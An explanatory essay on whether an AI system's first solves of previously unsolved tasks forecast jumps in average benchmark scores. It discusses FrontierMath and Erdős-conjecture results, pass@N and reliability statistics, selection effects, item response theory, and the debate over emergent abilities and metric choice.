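# First solutions of previously unsolved tasks as leading indicators of jumps in AI capability

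## First solves, average scores and capability jumps: the terms of the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In October 2025, the best single run solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved at least once, counting all runs of all models, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Neither figure is exact, because Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Which figure was the better guide to the following year?

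The 29% is the success rate a user could expect from one try at the time, and the 57% is the share of tasks that had been solved at least once. People who forecast AI disagree about how much weight to give the record of solved tasks, especially the newest first solves, in which an AI system solves a task that none had solved before. Some read a first solve as a sign that a larger advance is near. Others think average scores carry the same information with less noise.

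### The vocabulary

Ten invented puzzles are enough to define most of the terms. Model A attempts the whole set three times and model B attempts it once, in this order:

| Run | Puzzles solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, run 1 | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Model A, run 2 | 1, 3 | 20% |
| Model A, run 3 | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Model B, run 1 | 1, 4 | 20% |

The *average score* is the share of tasks that a system solves in one run, with one attempt per task. It is 20% in every run here. *Pass@N* is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in N attempts at each. Model A solved puzzles 1, 2 and 3 across its three runs, so its pass@3 is 30%. The *ever-solved share* is the share of tasks that any model solved in any run. Here it is 40%, because model B also solved puzzle 4. FrontierMath's 57% is an ever-solved share from 127 runs, which Epoch AI calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink".

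A *first solve* is the first verified success by any AI system on a task that none had solved before. The table contains four: puzzles 1 and 2 in the first run, puzzle 3 in model A's next run, and puzzle 4 when model B arrives. Humans may have solved the task long before. For example, the FrontierMath problems behind the 57% figure all have known answers. First solves of open mathematical conjectures, which humans haven't settled either, are rarer and more newsworthy.

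*Reliability* is the probability that a particular system solves a particular task on a single attempt. Model A solved puzzle 1 three times out of three, puzzle 2 twice and puzzle 3 once, which suggests reliabilities of very roughly 100%, 67% and 33%, though three attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The mean of a system's reliabilities over all ten puzzles is its expected average score.

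The same average can therefore come from very different success rates on individual puzzles. A system that always solves two of the ten puzzles and never solves the other eight scores 20%. A system that solves every puzzle one time in five also averages 20% in the long run. After fifty attempts per puzzle, the first system will still have solved only two, while the second will almost certainly have solved all ten at least once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the general point that a mean success rate does not show how the chances of success vary from task to task.

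A *capability jump* is a rise in average performance, on a fixed measure, that is clearly larger than the earlier trend implied for that period. If the best score on a benchmark has risen five points every six months, a rise of twenty-five points in the next six months is a jump, but a rise of six is not. The measure has to stay fixed because replacing the test can sharply raise scores even if the systems haven't changed.

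A *leading indicator* is a measurement that moves before the quantity of interest and improves forecasts of it beyond what that quantity's own past allows. The term comes from economics. *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1989) traces it to a list that Wesley Mitchell, Arthur Burns and their colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research drew up in late 1937. The paper's leading index is a forecast of growth in economic activity over the next six months, based on the leading variables and the past growth of activity itself.

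To count as a leading indicator, first solves must both precede rises in the average score and improve on forecasts made from past averages alone. Suppose a benchmark's ever-solved share and average score have both risen ten points a year for five years, with the ever-solved share always ahead. Extending the average's own trend line would have forecast it just as well. Now suppose the average was mostly flat, and each of its three sharp rises came about six months after a burst of first solves. The first solves would then have helped predict those rises and could count as a leading indicator, even if they didn't cause them.

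### Three different forecasts

A first solve might indicate that AI systems will soon solve the same task reliably, that they will succeed on similar tasks, or that their average performance will jump. Evidence for one of these predictions is not evidence for the others.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test built from 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all of them open in August 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra settled five over a series of attempts with varying budgets. It disproved one, about how many colours certain infinite graphs need, in six attempts out of six, and proved another in four out of four. It settled two others in only one attempt out of three each. The remaining 63 stayed open, although the model made 172 completed attempts on 56 of them. This is partly by design, since Bloom chose the problems so that solving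 one would not immediately solve another. Still, anyone who saw the model succeed six times out of six on one conjecture and expected it to solve the rest would have been wrong.

The similarity of problems is hard to judge in advance. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single new insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise them. Whether a first solve predicts success on similar problems depends on whether its method also works on them, and success alone doesn't show that it does.

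Solving a task once also does not guarantee that a model can solve it reliably. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking within company policy, and ran each task twenty times. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all twenty times. Claude Opus 5, which had the best average score at 66.5%, solved 48% all twenty times. Twenty out of twenty is a strict standard (a model with 95% reliability on a task would meet it only a little more than a third of the time), but the gap between 89% and 11% is still very large.

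The average can also move without new solves. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on these same business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in twenty tries barely changed. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. New solves can also be too unreliable to affect the average noticeably. For example, five first solves on a 100-task benchmark, each with a one-in-fifty chance of success per attempt, raise the expected average by a tenth of a percentage point.

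Epoch AI proposes to treat future FrontierMath gains on problems that some model has already solved as better reliability, and gains on problems that no model has solved as an advance in capability. The split is easy to compute. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that 11 of the 15 problems solved in a later record run on the benchmark's hardest tier had been solved before. "Capability" is narrower here than in "capability jump", which covers a sharp rise in the average score from either kind of gain.

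### The disagreement

The case for watching first solves starts with the *floor effect*, which is that a test can't distinguish weak systems from hopeless ones when they all score near zero. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran their benchmark under its standard rules, four of the five models scored 0%, and those zeros didn't show which of the four was closest to a proof. Averages can also miss progress higher up the scale. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes models that make real progress on hard questions while their scores hardly move, because the benchmark has few or no questions of that difficulty. A first solve on a harder task elsewhere would show that progress.

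Epoch AI argues that if today's models can produce the right ideas for a problem at all, future models are more likely to solve it reliably. A plausible reason is that training can only reward successful attempts if there are some, and a task that a model solves one time in fifty supplies them. The argument holds only if lucky guesses are nearly impossible. FrontierMath mostly meets this condition because its answers tend to be large integers or complicated expressions, but on a four-option multiple-choice test, twenty runs of blind guessing would give an ever-solved share above 99%.

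A first solve shows that AI can do a task at least once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the AI contributions to research mathematics up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that such contributions can happen. The same page says it is difficult to tell how common they are among problems of real interest, which is the point sceptics raise.

A first solve is an extreme value, the best result among all the attempts anyone has made, and extreme values grow with the number of attempts. Running the same models ten times as often will probably produce more first solves, even if the models haven't improved. For example, GPT-6 Astra settled two Erdős conjectures in the standard run, which cost roughly $20,000, and reached five only after further attempts raised the total cost to more than $220,000.

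A single result can also change an extreme value sharply. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines a measure that depends on a model's first failure rather than its first success. The measure is the largest problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes, so one mistake at size 10 lowers a model's score from 100 to 9. This sensitivity is useful for early warning but makes the score less stable than ordinary accuracy, which reacts more slowly. First solves are presumably also sensitive and unstable.

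Successes are also publicized more than failures. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao adds that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator", where the denominator is all the attempts and tasks that the reported success came from, including failures.

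Fame is also a poor guide to how much a result reveals. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the scores reflected reliability more than new abilities. The five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

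Finally, the sceptics argue that the average already includes the first solve. Each success counts in proportion to how often it recurs, so a fluke adds almost nothing while a dependable new skill counts in full, which is arguably how it should be. A model that solves a task once also may not go on to solve it regularly. Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@N "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model will achieve after more training. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a term they use broadly to include robustness and safety.

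The claim that the average contains all the useful information is weakest when scores are near zero. A score of 1% on a 100-task benchmark means one solved task, and the score alone can't show whether that was a fluke or the start of a rise in capability. The claim also fails for any task outside the benchmark. First solves may be most useful where averages are near zero and least useful where a benchmark has a long record of middling scores, so each camp may be right about a different range.

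### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to choose the tasks before the systems attempt them, or the set will end up favoring tasks the systems solved. Adamczewski and Bloom chose theirs in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős problems, picked the set from 652 open ones. Each of the five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A proof-checking program was used to determine which conjectures had been solved.

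The testers also have to know how many attempts lie behind each success, and hold that number steady when they compare one year with the next. An ever-solved share of 57% means something different after 127 runs than after a thousand. If the share and the number of runs both rise, the increase could come from better models or from more chances to succeed.

The remaining requirement is a comparison with simply extrapolating the average score, which takes more than one round of testing. One forecast would use only the average's history up to some past date to predict the average a year later. A second would also use the first solves up to that date. Repeating this over many dates and several benchmarks would show which forecast was more accurate. However early they came, first solves would be a leading indicator only if including them reduced the forecast errors.

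Such a test needs a definition of a jump that is fixed in advance. Stock and Watson had the same problem with recessions, so they defined a recession by a rule (roughly, six months of decline in their index of economic activity) that let them calculate its probability. They also chose their indicators on merit, and took only two of the seven variables in their proposed leading index from the index that the US Department of Commerce was using. Judging first solves on merit means counting those that no jump followed, as well as the jumps that no first solve preceded.

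## What one success reveals: the probability theory

A first solve is one success out of some number of attempts, and elementary probability limits what a forecaster can infer from it. Suppose a system has reliability p on a task, so each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

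1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 99% in five hundred. For N attempts with a success rate of p, this chance is close to N × p when N × p is small. Doubling the number of attempts then raises the chance of a first solve about as much as doubling the success rate, and we can't tell from the solve alone which of the two happened.

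Estimating reliability from a success is much harder. One success in eleven attempts gives an estimate of 9%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 41%. A system with 1% reliability would succeed exactly once in eleven attempts about 10% of the time, and a system with 30% reliability would do so about 9% of the time, so this record hardly distinguishes them.

The estimate is also too high if testers stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts it took. For a task with a true reliability of 1%, this method gives 4.7% on average, because a success on the first try produces an estimate of 100%.

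Repeated failures don't rule out a low reliability either. As a rule of thumb, N failures in a row rule out (at 95% confidence) only reliabilities above about 3/N. Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 132 times on each, and it never succeeded. For any one of those problems, a reliability of 2% is just below the cutoff, so a later first solve might need only more attempts.

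Reliability varies from task to task, sometimes widely. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 25 banking tasks, the model Opus failed eight tasks on all eight attempts and completed six others on all eight. Pass@N is therefore an average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over different values of p, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines it.

The spread in reliability matters because the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly the hardest ones. The chance that any one task remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the unsolved share of a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as a power of N, if enough tasks have reliabilities near zero. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. An unchanged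 model can therefore keep producing first solves as attempts accumulate.

### Tasks with many steps

The main theoretical reason to expect a sharp rise after a first solve comes from tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has k steps, the system gets each one right with probability q, and any mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the system's reliability on the task is q^k. For a task with ten steps:

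| Success rate per step (q) | Reliability per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 35% | nearly 100% |

Suppose q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal yearly steps. On a benchmark made up of such tasks, the average score would gain about 0.5 percentage points in the first year, then 2, 8 and 24. The last gain would count as a capability jump, even though q rises steadily. The first solve of a given task would probably come well before that jump. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one solve passes 50% when q reaches 0.68, while the chance on a single attempt doesn't pass 50% until q reaches 0.93. At the same yearly pace, that is a lead of two and a half years.

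The length of the lead depends on how many attempts the testers make. With 1,000 attempts, a solve becomes more likely than not at q = 0.48, and the lead is four and a half years. With one attempt, there is no lead. A forecaster who knows the date of a first solve but not the number of attempts behind it therefore can't tell how far away the steep part of the curve is. A first solve also precedes a jump only if q keeps rising. If q stalls at 0.7, first solves will continue to accumulate while the average stays at 2.8%.

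Mixing short and long tasks weakens the effect. If a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks of every length from one step to twenty, the average success rate is 5% at q = 0.5 and rises to about 7.5%, 12%, 20% and 40% as q increases to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This rise also accelerates, but past average scores would show the acceleration as it began, so first solves would add less information.

The model's assumptions are strong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to show that raising the success rate per step, q, from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the task a system can finish half the time from about 69 steps to 693. In the paper's experiments with language models, however, that rate fell as tasks went on. In robotics, an early action can leave objects in a position that makes a later one impossible. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*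 (2026) notes that, for this reason, subtasks that succeed separately don't automatically combine into a successful activity.

Another version of the model uses time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. This fitted data from the research organisation METR reasonably well. Under this model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete ten-hour tasks about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10).

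In February 2026, Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate declines as a task proceeds. At the typical rate of decline Hamilton found, the agent would have about a 6% chance of solving the ten-hour task in a single attempt, and an 88% chance, rather than 3%, of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

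If the agent's failure rate declines during a task, a first solve would be less surprising, and reliable success could be further off. Under the constant rate, 32 attempts give the agent an even chance of solving, at least once, a task 5.5 times as long as those it completes half the time. Under the declining rate, the task can be 17 times as long, so the agent has to improve more before it solves that task half the time on a single attempt.

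Ord raised a complication in 2025. Some tasks may be easier than others of the same length, and averaging over them would make the failure rate appear to decline even if it were constant on each task. The easy tasks would then account for most of the 6%, and 32 attempts at one of the hard tasks would probably all fail.

The steps may also differ greatly in difficulty. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (Naskręcki) describes eleven attempts at a seven-step problem. Every attempt got at least part of the first two steps, but only one fully found the last.

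A first solve does not show how a task's difficulty is spread across its steps, and the forecast depends on that spread. A task with ten steps at 70% reliability each has an overall reliability of 2.8%, and so does a task with nine steps at 99% and one at 3.1%. If the system improves so that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double on every step, reliability rises to 14% on the first task but only 6% on the second.

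### How selection weakens the evidence

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of some evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. In the ten-step task, a forecaster might be unsure whether a system has q = 0.7, with the steep rise fairly close, or q = 0.5, with the rise much further away. If the forecaster names one task in advance, the system has a 60% chance of solving it within 32 attempts if q = 0.7 and a 3% chance if q = 0.5. A success therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of q = 0.7, and a forecaster who had given q = 0.7 a 20% chance should now give it 83%.

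Suppose instead that the developers try many such tasks and announce a success on any of them:

| Tasks that could have led to an announcement | Chance of an announcement if q = 0.5 | Chance of an announcement if q = 0.7 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% | about 20 |
| 10 | 27% | over 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 96% | nearly 100% | 1.05 |

With 100 tasks, the same forecaster should move from 20% to only 21%, even though the success is just as real and the task just as hard, because an announcement was almost certain whether or not capability had jumped. The size of the update depends on how many tasks could have produced an announcement, which outsiders rarely know.

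Publishing the full count of solved tasks would make the result informative again. A system with q = 0.5 would be expected to solve about three of the 100 tasks, and a system with q = 0.7 about sixty, so almost any count would show which value is right. If the developers tried all 100 tasks and had no success to announce, q = 0.7 would be practically ruled out.

A system that attempts a large collection of very hard tasks is almost certain to solve some of them. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 tasks and attempts each once, it has a 98% chance of solving at least one. On average it will solve four, and any of these successes might look like a breakthrough to someone who hears only about that one.

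The same arithmetic applies when many competitors attempt one test. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) give an example, *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, in which programs predict twenty flips of a fair coin. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent programs will. The winner would get about 50% right on new flips. A correct proof of a hard theorem stays correct, unlike a lucky run of guesses, but the apparent reliability of the system that produced it tends to fall after the first solve.

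Møllersen and Holsbø also point out that real competitors aren't independent, because they often train on the same data or start from related models. Attempts to solve a hard problem aren't independent either. A thousand attempts that share a blind spot may provide no more chances of success than a few independent ones.

The best result improves in a fairly regular way as the number of attempts grows. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises the record by a little less than the one before.

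This regularity makes some extremes predictable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a small sample was to produce a particular rare output, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast results for much larger samples. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of one group of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They could do this because they had a probability for every sampled prompt and knew the number of prompts, but an announced first solve usually comes with neither piece of information.

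### Near zero, the two measures are one datum

Much of the argument over whether first solves or average scores give earlier warning doesn't apply when every model has scored zero. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the first solve is also what raises the best average from zero to 1%, so both indicators change at the same time.

Results with one success can still differ in how many attempts the testers made and how hard the solved task is. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one success in a single run gives an average of 1%. One success in 32 runs gives an ever-solved share of 1% but an average over all runs of 0.03%. Readers can calculate either figure from the number of successes and the number of attempts, but a first solve reported without the number of attempts gives them less information than the average does.

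*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with the difficulty of the task. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 88% if its ability is two units above the difficulty and 1.8% if it is four units below. In 32 attempts, a system four units below would have a 44% chance of solving the task at least once.

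The Rasch model supports using the average score to estimate ability. If several systems attempt the same tasks once each, the best estimate of a system's ability depends only on how many tasks it solved, not on which ones. This is because, in the formula for the probability of a whole set of results, the ability multiplies the total number of successes, and the difficulties enter separately. A system that solves the hardest task and misses an easy one gets the same estimate as a system that does the reverse, because the surprising miss cancels out the surprising success.

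A common extension of the Rasch model gives each task a second property, *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Each success then counts in proportion to the task's discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted this version to eight benchmarks that test whether models respond safely, and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. A statistical test rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. If the same is true of benchmarks for reasoning or mathematics, the plain average loses useful information about which tasks a system solved.

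That information is hard to use at the moment of a first solve, though. Until some system succeeds, the task's discrimination cannot be estimated, and its difficulty has only a lower bound. Both estimates improve slowly as more data comes in. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of human test-takers.

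### Which tasks carry the most information

We learn most about ability from attempts whose outcomes are most uncertain. The standard measure, *Fisher information*, is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, and to the square of the task's discrimination. For equally discriminating tasks, it peaks where the chance of success is 50%. An attempt at a task with a 1% chance of success gives about a twenty-fifth as much information on average. A success on that task counts about twice as much towards a higher estimate of ability as a success at 50%, but 99 in 100 attempts fail and hardly change the estimate.

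Repeated attempts at a hard task reveal more about ability than a single attempt does. Thirty-two attempts at a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt, recorded only as whether any succeeded, give nearly twice as much information as one attempt at a task with a 50% chance. They also cost 32 times as much. If easier tasks of the same kind exist, running those is usually a cheaper way to measure ability, so first solves are most useful when no such tasks exist.

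The most informative tasks change as systems improve. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model's ability rising during training and found that the most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard. They then built a test that matches each question to the model's current level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, this test used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet it predicted results on a related benchmark better and with less noise.

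Item response theory also helps explain what may follow a first solve. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates the expected score to a general index of AI capability. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard will tend to have a steep curve, because models become able to solve them at about the same level of capability. A first solve on such a benchmark is a better reason to expect scores to rise rapidly than a first solve on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty, where the solved task may just have been the easiest.

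### Do task difficulties lie on one scale?

All of this assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. Both versions of the theory above imply that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every task. If that were true, a first solve on one task would be evidence about all the others, and systems would be likely to solve the easier ones next.

FrontierMath gives the assumption some support. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved so far were each solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did. The clearest exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other group did and was the only system with a web search tool. The difficulty of those problems may have depended on access to obscure knowledge as well as on mathematical ability.

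The pattern also holds across benchmarks, but less strongly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations probably overstate how well a single scale describes capability, because some benchmarks include models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

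Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting one scale to six benchmarks at once worked less well than fitting a separate scale to each. Statistical models that allowed for several kinds of ability also did worse, so the result doesn't support a more complicated theory. It does suggest that a first solve is better evidence about other tasks in the same benchmark than about tasks elsewhere.

Even within a single benchmark, models with nearly the same average score can have different strengths. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Two of the models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction.

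Some of these differences have little to do with skill. Luo and colleagues found that models often did better or worse depending on whether the correct answer was, say, "Yes" or "No". When they removed this effect from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions. FrontierMath should be largely free of this problem, since its answers aren't chosen from a short list.

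Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the dimensions behind benchmark results. One general dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The title refers to this second dimension, because several of Anthropic's Claude models sit at one end.

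Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI treats the second dimension as weak evidence for separate abilities. The two explanations predict much the same benchmark scores but differ in what a first solve implies for other fields. A first solve in mathematics would be good evidence of coming gains elsewhere if there were a single ability. If the abilities were separate, it would forecast those gains only if developers were also doing the work the other fields need.

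## Experiments on sudden abilities and the choice of metric

When a task has many steps, a steady gain on each step can make the average score jump. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many of the jumps in language models' scores this explains. A finer measure should show gains building up before a jump if the scoring method caused it, but may show no earlier gain if the model itself changed suddenly.

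### Reports of sudden abilities

The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases of emergent abilities from earlier work. It defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Its graphs plot a model's score against its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Typically, the score stays near the level of random guessing as compute grows, then climbs well above it.

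Many of the cases are tasks that a model performs after reading a few worked examples. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. Scores rose in a similar way for unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and answering the exam questions in MMLU. Other cases are techniques that help only large models. For example, having a model write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations.

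Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, and found no clear pattern in the subjects of the emergent ones. Earlier models' failures were also a poor guide to what later models could do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on one test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they suggested, using about eight times as much compute.

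The jumps look sharp partly because the curves include few models. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ 14-fold in training compute, and the two largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher differ 43-fold. Even if the score climbed steadily across such a gap, the curve would show only a low point followed by a high one. The curves also plot scores against compute rather than time, so a jump on them would happen from one year to the next only if developers crossed the gap quickly.

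Wei and colleagues checked whether their metrics were hiding earlier progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the probability that LaMDA assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose even among models whose accuracy was near chance, but the rise gave no straightforward way to predict where accuracy would jump. On three tasks that require written answers, performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit.

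### The same answers under a different metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed a general explanation for sudden abilities. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. Even if the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, an exact-match score can rise sharply because it requires every token to be right, just as a task with many steps requires every step to be right. *Token edit distance*, which counts the corrections an answer needs, gives credit for each right token. If the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the exact-match score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

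To test this, they had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They then scored the same outputs by exact match and by edit distance. The ability appeared suddenly under exact match when the answer had four or five digits, while edit distance improved smoothly.

They also generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, had above-chance accuracy even under exact match. A model that succeeds on one question in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. The ability therefore seemed absent partly because there were too few questions, and a larger test would have recorded first solves from models that seemed unable to do the task.

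The paper's survey of BIG-Bench covers 39 metrics, and an automatic measure of sharpness flagged possible emergent abilities under at most five of them. In a list that Jason Wei labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is less striking than it looks. Testers use the two metrics on most tasks, so most leaps would show up under them whatever the cause. Changing the metric on the same task is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had shown a leap and rescored them with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and found that the leaps disappeared.

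The researchers also deliberately produced sudden abilities in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In small networks that compress and rebuild pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but showed a jump when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was right.

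Schaeffer and colleagues therefore showed that the choice of metric can create a leap by itself, and that it explains some of the best-known examples. They did not show that it explains all of them, and the paper explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

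A later study measured accuracy at each step of a task. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested 20 models on 100 questions about Korean dates, ages and zodiac signs, which take up to seven steps. Models trained with little compute scored near zero, and scores then rose sharply, to 45% for OpenAI's o1. Another model compared each answer with a worked solution to find the step where it went wrong. For each step, Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models. The lines predicted the accuracy of the five best at every intermediate step, but not at the last one.

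The last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, which is hardly a new ability, so Son and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. They expect that cutting the task into smaller steps would give straight lines throughout, but they didn't test this. Their explanation doesn't fully fit a failure at the last step alone, because accumulating errors would normally bend the lines for the later intermediate steps too. The test is also small. With 50 questions of each type, a model with a 1% chance on each question scores zero about 60% of the time. Either way, the result is a problem for forecasters, because the finer measure predicted everything except success on the whole task.

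### Leaps that finer measures also show

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by *pre-training loss* instead of size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

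On the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues had found with LaMDA, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement doesn't show skill. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that ignores the question and always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model has stopped being overconfident.

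Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the LaMDA result. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks, which would make the jump real. Their estimate depends on a guess about how the earlier paper scaled its scores.

The change at the threshold is less sudden than the word "emergent" suggests, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The threshold is also hard to use for forecasting. A developer can predict a future model's loss fairly well, but nobody knew that 2.2 was the critical value until some models had passed it, and the value doesn't carry over to models trained on different text.

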